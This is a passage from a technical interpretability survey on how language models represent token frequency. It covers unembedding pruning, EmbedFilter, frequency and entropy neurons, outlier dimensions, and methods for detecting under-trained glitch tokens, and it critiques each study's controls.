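Besides editing single tokens, Cho and colleagues deleted whole dimensions from the unembeddings of GPT-2, Pythia and GPT-J. They ranked the dimensions by how steep their slopes were in the regression, then set them to zero, starting with the flattest. They could delete 30–40% of the dimensions before the edited model's text scored below 0.80 against the original's on MAUVE, a similarity measure that reaches 1 when two collections of text are indistinguishable. When they started with the steepest slopes instead, the text deteriorated sharply from the start.

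Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the slopes measure a dimension's importance. But the steepest dimensions carry most of the model's preference for common tokens, which affects every prediction, so deleting them first was bound to do damage. Deleting dimensions in random order would have been a better control. A threshold of 0.80 is also lenient, given that GPT-2 scored 0.96 after the single-token edits.

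Cho and colleagues' other measure, the KL divergence between average predictions before and after, can miss damage in individual contexts. Such damage can be large. When Xu averaged out the weakest 5% of the unembedding's singular directions, the next-token loss rose by 0.17 to 1.23 nats, depending on the model, and the most probable token changed in 25–48% of documents. Equally long changes in random directions changed the most probable token in 10–29%. Cho and colleagues ranked dimensions differently, so their pruning may have been less harmful, but they didn't measure the next-token loss.

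### EmbedFilter

Another method removes frequency information to improve text embeddings, which are single vectors that represent whole texts and are used mainly for search and classification. Taking such a vector from a language model's last layer often gives mediocre results. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, published in June 2026, attributes this to common tokens. Multiplying the text embeddings by the unembedding matrix gave the highest scores mostly to tokens like " the", " a" and the comma, whatever the text was about.

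In an "average token" rebuilt from word frequencies, the logits of common tokens depended most on the unembedding's strongest and weakest singular directions. EmbedFilter removes the directions at both ends and keeps those in the middle. With this filter, Mistral's top tokens for a passage about interpreting GPT's internal activations changed from words like "the" and "in" to "hidden", "activation" and "lens".

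EmbedFilter also improved results on 49 datasets from MTEB, a standard benchmark for text embeddings. The largest gain came with Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose average score rose 14.1%, from 46.03 to 52.55, when the filter kept half of the directions. Keeping half raised the scores of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B by 3.0% to 7.8%, depending on the prompt. Scores stayed above the unfiltered ones even when the filter kept only one direction in eight.

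These gains are useful, but it's doubtful how much of them comes from removing frequency. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 896 directions, and discarding half of them removes 448, far more than are needed to remove one frequency direction. The paper compares several ways of halving the vectors, using another prompt with the same model:

| What the method removes | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.07 |
| Both ends of the spectrum (EmbedFilter) | 54.57 |
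| The half with the smallest singular values | 53.19 |
| The half with the largest singular values | 47.53 |
| The middle half | 47.13 |
| The directions that most affect the 100 most common tokens | 54.19 |
| A random half of the vector's numbers | 49.27 |

Removing the half of the singular directions with the smallest singular values achieves about 70% of EmbedFilter's gain. Removing the half with the largest lowers the score, although one would expect most of the frequency information to be there. Cho and colleagues found frequency mainly in the top principal components, and Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, notes that the largest singular direction of Llama 2's unembedding follows token frequency closely. Comparing the two halves isn't decisive, because the upper half also contains hundreds of directions with other information. For Mistral, an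 even larger share of the directions EmbedFilter removes come from the weak end. When it keeps half of the 4,096 directions, it discards only the 128 strongest, and the weakest directions make up about 94% of what it removes.

The weak directions that EmbedFilter discards aren't used only for frequency. An attention head has to distribute a fixed amount of attention even when no earlier token is relevant, and models learn to send the surplus to the first token. Cancedda found that an early layer of Llama 2 13B marks this token with a large vector that lies almost entirely in the weakest 5% of directions, where it hardly affects the logits. Filtering out weak directions at an early layer made the model's text repetitive and incoherent. When Cancedda kept the weakest 5% and removed the next-weakest 25% after layer 12, the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74. EmbedFilter operates after the last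 layer, so it can't disrupt attention this way.

At the final layer, the weak directions also help the model choose the next token. Xu found that an unusually large share of the difference between two common tokens lies in the weakest 5% of directions, and that this share is 1.3 to 1.6 times as large for the two leading candidates in a given context. The weak directions therefore distinguish common tokens, as the EmbedFilter paper reports, but they also contain information about which token fits the context. A search engine doesn't need to predict the next token, so discarding that information might improve text embeddings for reasons unrelated to frequency.

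Whitening, an older method that evens out the variation in a set of text embeddings, raised the same model's score to 53.04, a gain about two thirds as large as EmbedFilter's. Whitening uses a sample of texts but no token frequencies.

The paper's measure of a direction's effect on common tokens also has a problem. It removes the direction from the average token and divides the total change in the tokens' logits by the total size of those logits. The logits are roughly log frequencies, perhaps −5 for a common token and −15 for a very rare one. Shifting every logit by 1 has no effect on the softmax, but it would count as a 20% change for the common token and 7% for the rare one. Part of the apparent effect at the strong end may therefore come from the component that all unembeddings share.

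A more direct test would remove only the average-token vector from the text embeddings and keep the other 895 dimensions. If frequency is the main problem, this should produce most of the improvement.

### A token-length direction that could be deleted

In some models, a linear probe can also read a token's length in characters from its embedding. When Pythia-70M continues text with lines of roughly equal width, it raises the probability of a newline where a line should end. In an informal experiment, deleting the length direction from the embeddings had little or no effect on these newline predictions, and adding more of it made no significant difference, even though the task seems to require information about token length. In another model, changing the length direction strongly affected whether lines ended after 80 characters.

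The result for Pythia-70M doesn't prove that the model ignores token length. Several directions may encode token length, just as Andric found more than one direction that affects word frequency. Later layers could also identify the token from the rest of its embedding and compute its length from that.

The same caution applies to frequency in input embeddings that are separate from the unembedding. If deleting the frequency direction there didn't hurt the model's performance, the layers might still be recovering each token's frequency from its identity. No layer after the unembedding can compensate, so deleting the direction there must change the predictions unless the final hidden state has no component along it.

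## Neurons and dimensions that shift predictions toward common tokens

Steering and editing show how the output layer responds when someone changes the frequency signal, but not whether the network itself changes that signal from one context to the next. The best evidence on this comes from the last layer, where researchers have found neurons and individual dimensions of the hidden state that affect how strongly a model prefers common tokens.

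### A frequency vector over the logits

Each transformer layer includes a feed-forward network, or MLP, which computes several thousand numbers from the hidden state, one activation per neuron. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the hidden state. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after the last layer's MLP, so its neurons have a fairly simple effect on the logits.

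Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, looked for last-layer neurons that move predictions towards or away from the unigram distribution. They described this movement with a vector v that has one entry for every token w in the vocabulary:

v(w) = ln f(w) − (average of ln f over the vocabulary),

where f(w) is the token's frequency. In the toy vocabulary, the log₁₀ counts were 7, 5, 3 and 1, with an average of 4, so in base-10 units v is (3, 1, −1, −3). Adding k × v to the logits multiplies each token's probability by its frequency to the power k, before rescaling, as steering along the frequency direction did. The frequency direction has only as many numbers as the hidden state, but the unembedding converts a step along it into roughly a multiple of v.

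Stolfo and colleagues measured how much of a neuron's effect depends on v in four steps:

1. Run the model on ordinary text and record the logits, l.
2. Replace the neuron's activation with its average over a sample of text and recompute the logits, l′. The average absolute change in the loss is the neuron's total effect.
3. Add the multiple of v that restores the original component along v, which is ((l · v − l′ · v) / (v · v)) × v. The average absolute change in the loss that remains is the direct effect.
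4. Calculate 1 − (direct effect / total effect). This is the share of the effect that depends on frequency.

Suppose step 2 changes the logits of "the", "into", "chord" and "hedgehog" by −1.4, −0.6, +0.4 and +1.6 (invented numbers). The dot product of these changes with v is −10, and v · v is 20, so step 3 adds 0.5 × v, or (1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5). The changes that remain are only 0.1 up or down, so nearly all of this neuron's effect is along v. Step 3 would make hardly any difference for a neuron that raised only the logit of " Paris".

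### Token frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues ran their main experiment on Pythia 410M. They took token frequencies from the Pile, the model's training corpus, and ran the ablations on 25,600 tokens of the web corpus C4. For some last-layer neurons, a substantial share of ablation's effect on the loss depended on v, and ablation clearly changed the KL divergence between the unigram distribution and the model's prediction. They called these token frequency neurons.

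They suggest that the neurons help adjust the model's confidence. Pythia 410M's predictions were closer to the unigram distribution when they had higher entropy, meaning that they spread probability over more tokens.

GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B also have neurons with a share of about 0.6. Other neurons in both models have clearly negative shares. The effect of these negative-share neurons on the loss grew when step 3 restored the component along v, so that component must partly offset their other effects.

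In GPT-2 Small, a different group called entropy neurons had a much larger effect on how far the model's predictions were from the unigram distribution. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into the unembedding's weakest directions, so they barely change the logits directly. But they make the hidden state longer, so the final normalisation shrinks its other components, which makes the model less confident.

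Entropy neurons could also bring predictions closer to the unigram distribution without writing along the frequency direction. Much of GPT-2 Small's preference for common tokens comes from the vector that its final normalisation adds after rescaling the hidden state. When entropy neurons shrink the hidden state, this vector stays the same size, so it has more weight in the prediction.

Function words are a confound here too, since a neuron that made them more likely in general would have a large component along v. Repeating step 3 with a vector that only separates function words from other words would help distinguish such a neuron from one that favors common tokens.

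### A neuron that suppresses common tokens

Neuron 417 in Pythia 410M's last layer moves predictions towards the unigram distribution when its activation rises. Its output weights point against v, so it lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. This can bring a prediction closer to the unigram distribution when the prediction favours common tokens even more than that distribution does.

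Suppose that common tokens make up 90% of all text, but in some context the model gives them 97% of the probability. Lowering their logits brings the total back towards 90%, and it also makes the prediction less certain. More generally, adding a small multiple k of v to the logits changes the KL divergence by about

k × (A − U),

where A is the average log frequency of tokens under the model's prediction and U is the same average under the unigram distribution. A neuron that pushes against common tokens has a negative k, so it reduces the divergence wherever A is larger than U.

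Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model, on average, predicts common tokens too often, but their result doesn't require this. If the model's average predictions matched the token frequencies exactly, A would equal U on average over all positions. A would still be larger than U in many contexts, and the neuron could be most active in those.

The plot for this neuron also covers only positions where the model's top choice was correct. Models are more often right about common tokens, so A is probably high at those positions. Some of the apparent bias may come from comparing predictions on C4 with frequencies from the Pile, which contains a lot of code.

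Neuron 417 has a different effect in repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100 tokens followed by a copy of them, so that it could predict the second half by copying. Four of the six token frequency neurons they tracked became much more active in the second half. When they capped neuron 417's activation at its average, entropy rose, so the neuron had been making the model more confident. The neuron slightly lowered the loss on tokens that the model already predicted well, and raised it by more on tokens it predicted badly.

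A constant push against common tokens could produce both effects. It spreads the probability out when the leading candidates are common tokens, and it weakens the main alternatives when those are common and the model is copying a rarer word.

### Outlier dimensions

Macocco and colleagues studied the last hidden state. Some of its dimensions, which are single numbers in the vector, have extreme values in almost any context. The researchers ran eight models from 2022 to 2024 on their 50,000 Wikipedia passages and ranked the absolute values of all dimensions across all passages. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its median value fell in the top 1%, which means it was extreme for at least half of the passages. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers among its 3,584 to 5,120 dimensions.

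They then set the outliers to zero and had the models predict the next token again:

| Model | Outliers | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy without outliers | Distinct predictions, intact | Distinct predictions without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
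| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Setting these dimensions to zero in Pythia, Mistral, Llama, OLMo and Qwen lowered accuracy by 5 to 18 percentage points and made the predictions more varied. Setting the same number of random dimensions to zero changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points, but this is a weak control because random dimensions usually have much smaller values.

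Macocco and colleagues also tested keeping only the outlier dimensions. Pythia 12B then predicted " the" for 15,272 of the passages and " a" for 5,015. It was right 4.7% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% when they kept random dimensions instead.

They also compared how often each model ranked a token first with the token's frequency in Wikipedia text. On log scales, the slope for Pythia 12B was 1.35 with the outliers and 0.74 without them. A slope above 1 means the model ranks common tokens first disproportionately often. It doesn't necessarily mean the model gives them too much probability, because a token with a probability of 20% in many contexts may rank first in most of them.

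### How the other dimensions outweigh the outliers

A logit is a sum of products, one for each dimension of the hidden state, so it splits into a contribution from the outlier dimensions and one from the rest. In Pythia 12B, the 36 outlier dimensions add about 5 to the logits of the common tokens they promote, about as much as the other 5,084 dimensions contribute when the model predicts one of those tokens.

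The outliers raise the logit of " the" even where " the" would be wrong. When Pythia 12B predicts " States", they add about 5 to the logit of " the" and only a modest amount to that of " States". " States" still gets the higher logit because the other dimensions favour it by more than that difference.

Macocco and colleagues found the same pattern in Mistral, Llama, OLMo and Qwen. OLMo's outliers lower the logits of all the tokens examined but lower those of the favoured tokens least, which has the same effect after the softmax.

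The outliers therefore act like a constant term. The mean hidden state serves as the frequency direction, so the outliers are probably just its largest entries, and setting them to zero removes a large part of it. The experiment shows that predictions depend on this constant preference for common tokens, but not that the network adjusts the preference to the context. Setting the outliers to their averages instead of zero would test whether it does. If the outliers are almost constant, accuracy should hardly fall.

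Fixed weights seem to produce much of this constant term. In Pythia 12B, outlier dimensions contain 20 of the 39 unusually large entries in the final normalisation's bias and 25 of the 43 in the second-strongest output direction of the last MLP.

A model could spread the same preference over thousands of dimensions, so it is less obvious why a few stand out. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability series, provisionally attributes outlier dimensions in transformers to the Adam optimiser, which scales the updates to each dimension separately. The article rules out layer normalisation and rounding errors as the source.

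Pythia 12B also preferred common tokens before it had many outlier dimensions. At step 500 of training, it had only one, and zeroing it made no difference to accuracy. Yet the model predicted only 667 distinct tokens for the 50,000 passages and chose tokens such as " the", " that" and " and" too often. More outliers appeared from about step 3,000. Only 11 of the 38 outliers at step 4,000 were still outliers at the end of training, so the dimensions that carry the preference can change.

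### OPT, Gemma and StableLM

In OPT and Gemma, the outliers' contributions to the logits nearly cancel out, so zeroing them barely affects accuracy. Both models still predict common tokens about as disproportionately as the other models do, with slopes of 1.34 and 1.30, so the preference must come from other dimensions. A model can evidently have a frequency direction that is not concentrated in a few dimensions.

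OPT and Gemma are the only models of the eight with tied weights. If common tokens shared a few very large entries in a tied matrix, the tokens' input embeddings would contain those entries too, which might interfere with how the model processes the tokens. This is speculative, and two models are too few to rule out other causes. Gemma, for instance, is also the only one of the eight trained by distillation, in which a model learns from another model's predictions.

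StableLM's results are stranger. Zeroing its outliers lowered accuracy more than in any other model, but it also made the predictions much less varied and raised the slope from 1.27 to 1.72. The outliers may suppress the preference for common tokens, or zeroing them may damage the model's use of context so badly that it predicts common tokens by default.

### Outliers and input tokens in BERT

*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) studies outliers in the hidden layers of BERT and the related model RoBERTa. It replicates the finding that disabling 48 of BERT base's 110 million parameters lowers its performance on MNLI, a test of language understanding, by nearly 30%.

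In both models, the size of these outliers tracks the input token's frequency, and the outliers also helped attention heads focus on special tokens. BERT tended to predict more common tokens when Puccetti and colleagues removed the outliers, but when Macocco and colleagues removed outliers from the models they tested, most predicted rarer tokens.

Macocco and colleagues note that the two studies used different kinds of model and different definitions of an outlier. Where the outliers are removed may matter too. Removing them from BERT's hidden layers probably disrupts its use of context, and without context, the best guess is a common token. Removing them from the last layer directly takes away the bias toward common tokens. If this explains the difference, equally harmful damage of other kinds should also shift BERT's predictions toward common tokens.

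### Traces of the input token's frequency in other layers

Language models, unlike BERT, have to predict a token they haven't seen, so information about the current token may become less useful in later layers. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, measured how much the hidden states of common and rare tokens changed between adjacent layers of small six-layer transformers. The hidden states of common tokens changed more at every layer, but in the language models this difference faded towards the top layers.

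They also prevented the other positions from attending to a chosen token, and measured how much the hidden states at those positions changed. Hiding a rare token generally changed them more than hiding a common one. The extreme influence of the rarest tokens disappeared in models trained with 10% of their input tokens randomly replaced.

Word class could explain much of this, because Voita and colleagues also found that prepositions and conjunctions changed more and influenced other tokens less. These measurements compare whole groups of hidden states, so they can't show whether frequency lies along a direction.

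Probes can read the current token's frequency from Pythia's hidden states. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides the most careful test of whether the model uses this information, checking whether Pythia processes rare and common input tokens differently.

In the copying task, the model should predict D after a sequence like A B C D … A B C. All the tokens in a sequence came from the same frequency band, and the bands were matched for token length. An algorithm searched five Pythia models for the connections between attention heads and MLPs needed for the task. It ran three times per model in each of five conditions (four frequency bands and a mixed condition), which gave 75 circuits.

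Circuits for rare tokens were larger, and circuits for different frequency bands contained different connections. But connections found for only one band generally helped just as much on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The paper found no reliable evidence of separate computations for rare and common tokens, though its tests could have missed advantages smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It compared connections between components rather than directions in the hidden state, so a frequency signal could still pass through the same circuit for every band.

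### Neurons for predicting rare tokens

Three papers from 2025 report last-layer neurons that matter especially when the correct next token is rare. In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) set one neuron at a time to its average activation and measured the average absolute change in the loss on rare tokens. In Pythia 410M, most of the influential neurons followed a power law when ranked by this change. The top 1.7% lay above it, on what they call a plateau. Some plateau neurons made rare tokens more likely and others less likely. The plateau developed gradually during training.

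*Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) reports a similar plateau, of about 1% of neurons, in larger Pythia and GPT-2 models. *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) reports one of 15 to 20 neurons. In both papers, the plateau was absent when the correct tokens were common. The sizes of the plateaus are not directly comparable because the papers define "rare" differently. For instance, one uses the lower half of the frequency distribution, while another uses the lowest 15% but leaves out the very rarest tokens because they behaved inconsistently.

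These may not be specialists in rare tokens at all. If a neuron adds a small multiple k of v to the logits, the loss on the correct token w changes by about

k × (A − ln f(w)),

where A is again the average log frequency under the prediction. For a common token, ln f(w) is usually close to A, so the change is small. For a token a thousand times rarer than that average, it is 6.9 × k. A few token frequency neurons would therefore stand out on rare tokens and blend in on common ones, which is the reported pattern. Since the studies by Stolfo and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues both cover Pythia 410M, it would be easy to check whether neuron 417 is on the plateau.

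Plateau neurons tend to be active together only slightly more than other neurons do. Liu and colleagues needed 72–81% as many principal components as there were neurons to capture 95% of the variation in their activations, compared with 82–90% for random groups. If one shared signal controlled the neurons, a single component would be enough. Plateau neurons could still all push the logits along v, since neurons with similar output weights can respond to different contexts.

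The papers also conclude that the neurons don't form separate modules. The evidence on whether they cluster is mixed. The plateau neurons clustered about twice as strongly as random ones in some models when measured by mutual information, but the difference was statistically significant only in Pythia 2.8B. In Liu's experiments on Pythia 410M and GPT-2 XL, which used correlation instead, they clustered no more than random neurons.

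The evidence against dedicated attention heads is more consistent. In Pythia 410M, removing the most influential head lowered the plateau neurons' activation by 7.8%, compared with 7.1% for a random head and 42% for all the heads in a layer. Liu describes the findings as correlational.

### Sparse autoencoders

If frequency were an important feature in the middle layers, we might expect sparse autoencoders to find it. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a large set of directions, called latents, using only a few at a time. Every token has a frequency, so a latent for frequency would probably be active on a large share of tokens.

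*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) classifies the SAE latents of Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than a tenth of tokens. The classes include latents for position in the text, the current topic, the first letter of the next token and entropy regulation, but there is no class for token frequency.

The latents that come closest to tracking frequency are the "meaningful-word" latents in early layers, which separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words. Word class predicts when many of these latents are active, scoring about 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A latent that tracked frequency could score about as well, because function words are so common. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the frequently active latents, so a frequency latent may be among the rest. One candidate is a pair of latents they couldn't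 interpret, which reconstructs most of the hidden states' top principal component. A simple way to look for a frequency latent would be to correlate each latent's activation with the log frequency of the current token, within a single word class.

### One direction, many components

The evidence suggests that many parts of the model write to one direction at the output layer. The most direct test comes from ablations by Stolfo and colleagues, who restored a single component of the logits. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, this removed about 60% of the effect of the neurons most closely tied to frequency, and the rest came from other changes to the logits.

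Zeroing the outlier dimensions is less targeted, since it also removes everything else those dimensions contribute. It also leaves some frequency information in place. In Pythia 12B, the rank correlation between a token's frequency and how often the model chose it fell only from 0.70 to 0.53.

Macocco and colleagues suggest that their outliers and the token frequency neurons may be two aspects of one mechanism, but leave this to future work. To help test this, one could combine the two methods by zeroing Pythia 12B's outliers and then restoring the logits' component along v. If accuracy returned to nearly 43%, the outliers would matter mainly because of frequency. If it stayed near 34%, the outliers would have to carry something else that the model needs.

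## Whether the direction is only the absence of other features

Ablations show that models depend on a preference for common tokens at the output layer, but not that the vectors at the rare end share anything the model has learned. A commenter on Osier's 2024 survey of 20 models suggested that "rareness" might instead be just "the absence of every other feature". A token that rarely or never occurs gets almost no gradient, so its vector may stay near its starting point while other tokens gain features during training.

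The commenter added that steering along such a direction should have weak or inconsistent effects, because the rare end would hold little except numerical noise. Osier did need very large steering vectors, but the arithmetic of the output layer adequately explains this, so their size is very weak evidence for the objection.

Osier mostly agreed with the comment. A model can't learn a token that never occurs, and the direction also works less well for tokens that occur only once or twice. Osier's example was the two rarest characters in the Shakespeare models, which were large outliers.

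The example is slightly odd because, with nanoGPT's default settings for this text, training goes over the text about 80 times. A character that occurs once comes up about 80 times, or never if it is in the tenth of the text that nanoGPT holds out. Being an outlier also doesn't tell us where a vector is. A vector that never moved, one that shrank to almost nothing and one that training pushed far away could all miss the regression line.

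### Four meanings of "absence"

The simplest possibility is that rare tokens keep their random starting vectors. These would all have about the same length, because the length of a random vector with thousands of dimensions varies very little. Any two would be almost perpendicular, since the cosine similarity between random vectors in 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of only 0.016.

If the developers use weight decay, the vectors may shrink instead, but they keep their random directions, so any two of them are no more similar in direction than they were at the start.

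Perhaps training handles rare tokens normally, but common tokens acquire more features. Suppose there are 100 possible features, each with a direction of length 1 perpendicular to all the others, and a token's vector is the sum of its features' directions. The dot product of this vector with the sum of all 100 directions is the number of features the token has, so a token with 40 features scores 40. If the number of features rises with log frequency, a probe will find a direction that predicts frequency well, even though none of the 100 features represents frequency.

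In this example, the token with 40 features also has the longer vector (6.3 versus 3.2). Two tokens with 40 randomly chosen features each would have a cosine similarity of about 0.4, compared with 0.1 for two tokens with 10 each, so common tokens should resemble each other more than rare ones do. The argument works only if features are either present or absent. If many features have two opposite values, such as singular and plural, their contributions to the sum largely cancel, and the sum no longer indicates how many features a token has.

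The last possibility is that training actively pushes the vectors of rare tokens to a shared place, as the gradient at the output layer suggests. This would hardly be "absence", since the vectors would have moved a long way and would resemble each other. The movement should slow, at least under plain gradient descent. If the hidden state stays constant, the push on an unseen token is proportional to its probability p, so 1/p grows by the same amount at every step. Once p is small, each halving takes twice as many steps as the one before and lowers the logit by only 0.7.

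| What happens to an unseen token | Length of its vector | Similarity to other unseen tokens | Change across checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps its starting vector | As at the start | About 0 | None |
| Its vector shrinks | Falls towards zero | About 0 | Shorter, same direction |
| It gains few features | Shorter than for common tokens | Lower than among common tokens | Small, while common tokens gain features |
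| Training pushes it away | Well above zero, possibly long | High | Steady movement that slows down |

When the vectors of rare tokens stay unchanged or shrink during training, they remain scattered around their starting average, which is normally close to zero. This alone doesn't create a frequency direction. A probe can separate these vectors from those of common tokens only if the common tokens' vectors share a component that shifts them away from zero in one direction.

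### Two indicators for under-trained tokens

The obvious tokens to test are those in the vocabulary that almost never appear in the training data. They exist because developers usually build the tokenizer separately, often from different text than the model trains on. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username in GPT-2's vocabulary. People call these glitch tokens because models may respond to them with garbled or unrelated text.

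Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched a wide range of open models for under-trained tokens. Several of those in StarCoder2, a code model whose tokenizer training data are public, come from one document that repeats a run-together piece of Lorem ipsum to show how long a Java variable name can be. Many others are fragments left over when the tokenizer merged them into longer tokens, such as GPT-2's " TheNitrome", a piece of " TheNitromeFan". *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* also reports that such word fragments cause glitch behaviour in GPT-2 when they are rare enough.

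For models with separate embeddings, Land and Bartolo use the length of the token's embedding. Only weight decay can change the embedding of an unseen token, so its length should either shrink towards zero or stay at its starting value, which is typically low. This indicator needs no examples of unused tokens.

For tied models they use the unembedding, where the push on unseen tokens should leave them all in a similar direction. The method starts from tokens that are almost certainly untrained, such as placeholders reserved for future use, or single bytes that never occur in valid UTF-8 text. It averages their vectors and measures every other token's cosine distance from this average:

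distance(w) = 1 − cos(u(w), average of the unused tokens' vectors).

Suppose two unused tokens have the vectors (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). Their average is (−3, 0), because the second numbers, which could be left over from random starting values, cancel out. A token at (−2, 0.5) looks under-trained because its cosine distance from this average is only 0.03, while a token at (1, 2) doesn't, because its distance is 1.45. If the unused tokens had merely kept their random starting vectors, their average would be close to zero and its direction would be meaningless, so the method can work only if the unused tokens share a component.

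That shared component could be the one that all tokens have in an anisotropic matrix. Land and Bartolo also tried versions that correct for a component common to the whole vocabulary, but found the simple version sufficient.

### Checking the indicators against true counts

OLMo's training data are public, so Land and Bartolo could compare the indicators for OLMo v1.7 7B with how often each token occurs in the first pass over the data. They didn't need a stand-in corpus like the one that weakens Osier's survey. All the indicators correlated strongly with the counts across ten orders of magnitude, not just for rare tokens. OLMo has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so the result covers both embedding length and the direction of the unembedding.

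They also checked the tokens' effect on the model's behaviour, using repetitive prompts that make a normal token very likely to come next. A token counted as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% on every prompt. Of the 49,575 OLMo tokens they tested, 191 met this condition. The 993 tokens that the indicator ranked as most suspicious, 2% of those tested, included 175 of the 191, or about 92% (their results table gives 178 instead of 175).

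The results for models that share a tokenizer are informative too:

| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | 49 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 200 | 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 | 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 14 | 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 | 993 |

The GPT-NeoX tokenizer was trained on the Pile, as were GPT-NeoX and Pythia. OLMo uses almost the same tokenizer on different data and has more than ten times as many confirmed tokens as Pythia. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed token in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2 itself.

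This comparison also helps control for a probe's confounds, such as a token's length, script and part of speech, because these are the same in every model that uses the token. They can't explain why a token is under-trained in one model and normal in another. The most likely reason is how often each model saw the token in training, although the models also differ in size and training settings. Those differences can matter a lot. Gemma 2B has 3,161 confirmed under-trained tokens, while Gemma 7B has only 800 with the same vocabulary.

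### Separate embeddings depend on weight decay

For separate embeddings, the objection is largely right about unseen tokens. Whether their vectors shrink or stay where they started depends on the weight decay, and Land and Bartolo happened to find models with three different settings:

- OLMo v1.7 applies weight decay to all embeddings, and the lengths for untrained tokens are close to zero.
- Pythia and GPT-NeoX apply it only to weights used in the current step, which exempts missing tokens. Their untrained tokens have short embeddings, but the lengths aren't close to zero.
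- The first version of OLMo applies no weight decay. There the lengths aren't close to zero either, and embedding length doesn't work as an indicator, so one has to use the unembeddings.

The two OLMo versions also differ in their training data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay. But the embedding of an unseen token matches the arithmetic in all three cases. A similar weight decay setting could explain why Lopardo and colleagues found almost constant embedding lengths in OLMo-1B.

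The developers' settings for newer models are often unknown. fi-le's *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data* reports about 936 tokens in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS whose embeddings are very short, with lengths around 2. If these vectors have 2,880 numbers each, as in GPT-OSS-120B, the numbers have a typical magnitude of about 0.04. That would be a plausible starting value, since GPT-2's starting values have a standard deviation of 0.02. The vectors may have barely moved during training, or they may have started longer and partly decayed. The short padding rows in Qwen3.8-27B are ambiguous in the same way.

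Comparing checkpoints would settle this. If an unseen token's vector gets shorter but keeps its direction, weight decay is responsible, and if the vector doesn't change, it is still at its initial value. A finished model can be tested this way only if someone has kept its initial weights.

The behaviour of unseen tokens can't distinguish the two cases either. In *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, Willison describes a test in which the model has to repeat a string and nothing else. Given the token " Nameeee", the model sometimes produced an emoji and sometimes a mathematical expression. DeepSeek-V3 has separate embeddings, so these unstable guesses are roughly what one would expect if the model received a vector with no useful content, whether random or close to zero.

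### Unembeddings move even when a token is absent

Cosine distance worked well for finding unseen tokens in OLMo, which is possible only if their unembeddings share a direction. BERT's unused tokens, which also resemble rare ones, suggest a shared direction too.

A single token can behave differently in the input and output matrices. Jamba v0.1, a 2024 model from AI21, has a marker that opens every text the model reads. Land and Bartolo found clear signs that the marker was present in the training data, yet Jamba never gave it a probability above about 1 in 100 million. Evidently, training taught the model to process the marker as an input but never to produce it, so the token is common for the input matrix and rare for the output matrix.

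Miyashita (2026) reports more evidence of the push in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, but interprets it differently. The method splits the unembedding matrix into singular directions and lists the 20 tokens that score highest on each. In Gemma-2-2B, the strongest direction is almost four times as strong as the next, and its top tokens are words with the long s, an old letter that looks like an f, as in "myſelf". A closely related set of tokens scores highest on another direction, and the average cosine similarity between their vectors is 0.88.

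Miyashita concludes that Gemma's training data must include a large amount of text from before the nineteenth century, but it seems at least as likely that the data includes little of it. Land and Bartolo had found many tokens with the long s among the under-trained ones in the first Gemma models, which also have a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Old books may have been common in the text used to build the tokenizer but rare in the text used to train the model. Training the output layer would then have pushed the vectors for all these tokens in the same direction, making them very similar.

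The 20 tokens were selected for scoring high on one direction, so they were bound to be somewhat similar. But in GPT-OSS-120B, where the strongest direction has the comma, "and", "the" and "to" at the top, tokens selected in the same way have an average similarity of only 0.30. The sign of a singular direction is arbitrary, so either end could appear at the top of the list. Both models may have a direction that runs from rare to common, with Gemma's list showing the rare end and GPT-OSS's list the common end. Training counts for the long-s tokens would test this, and the indicators of under-training could serve as a rough substitute.

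If it is right, the high similarity among rare tokens is also evidence against the idea that they merely have fewer features, because tokens with fewer features should be less similar to each other than common tokens are. Vector length is less useful here because its relation to frequency changed sign with Coupled Adam.

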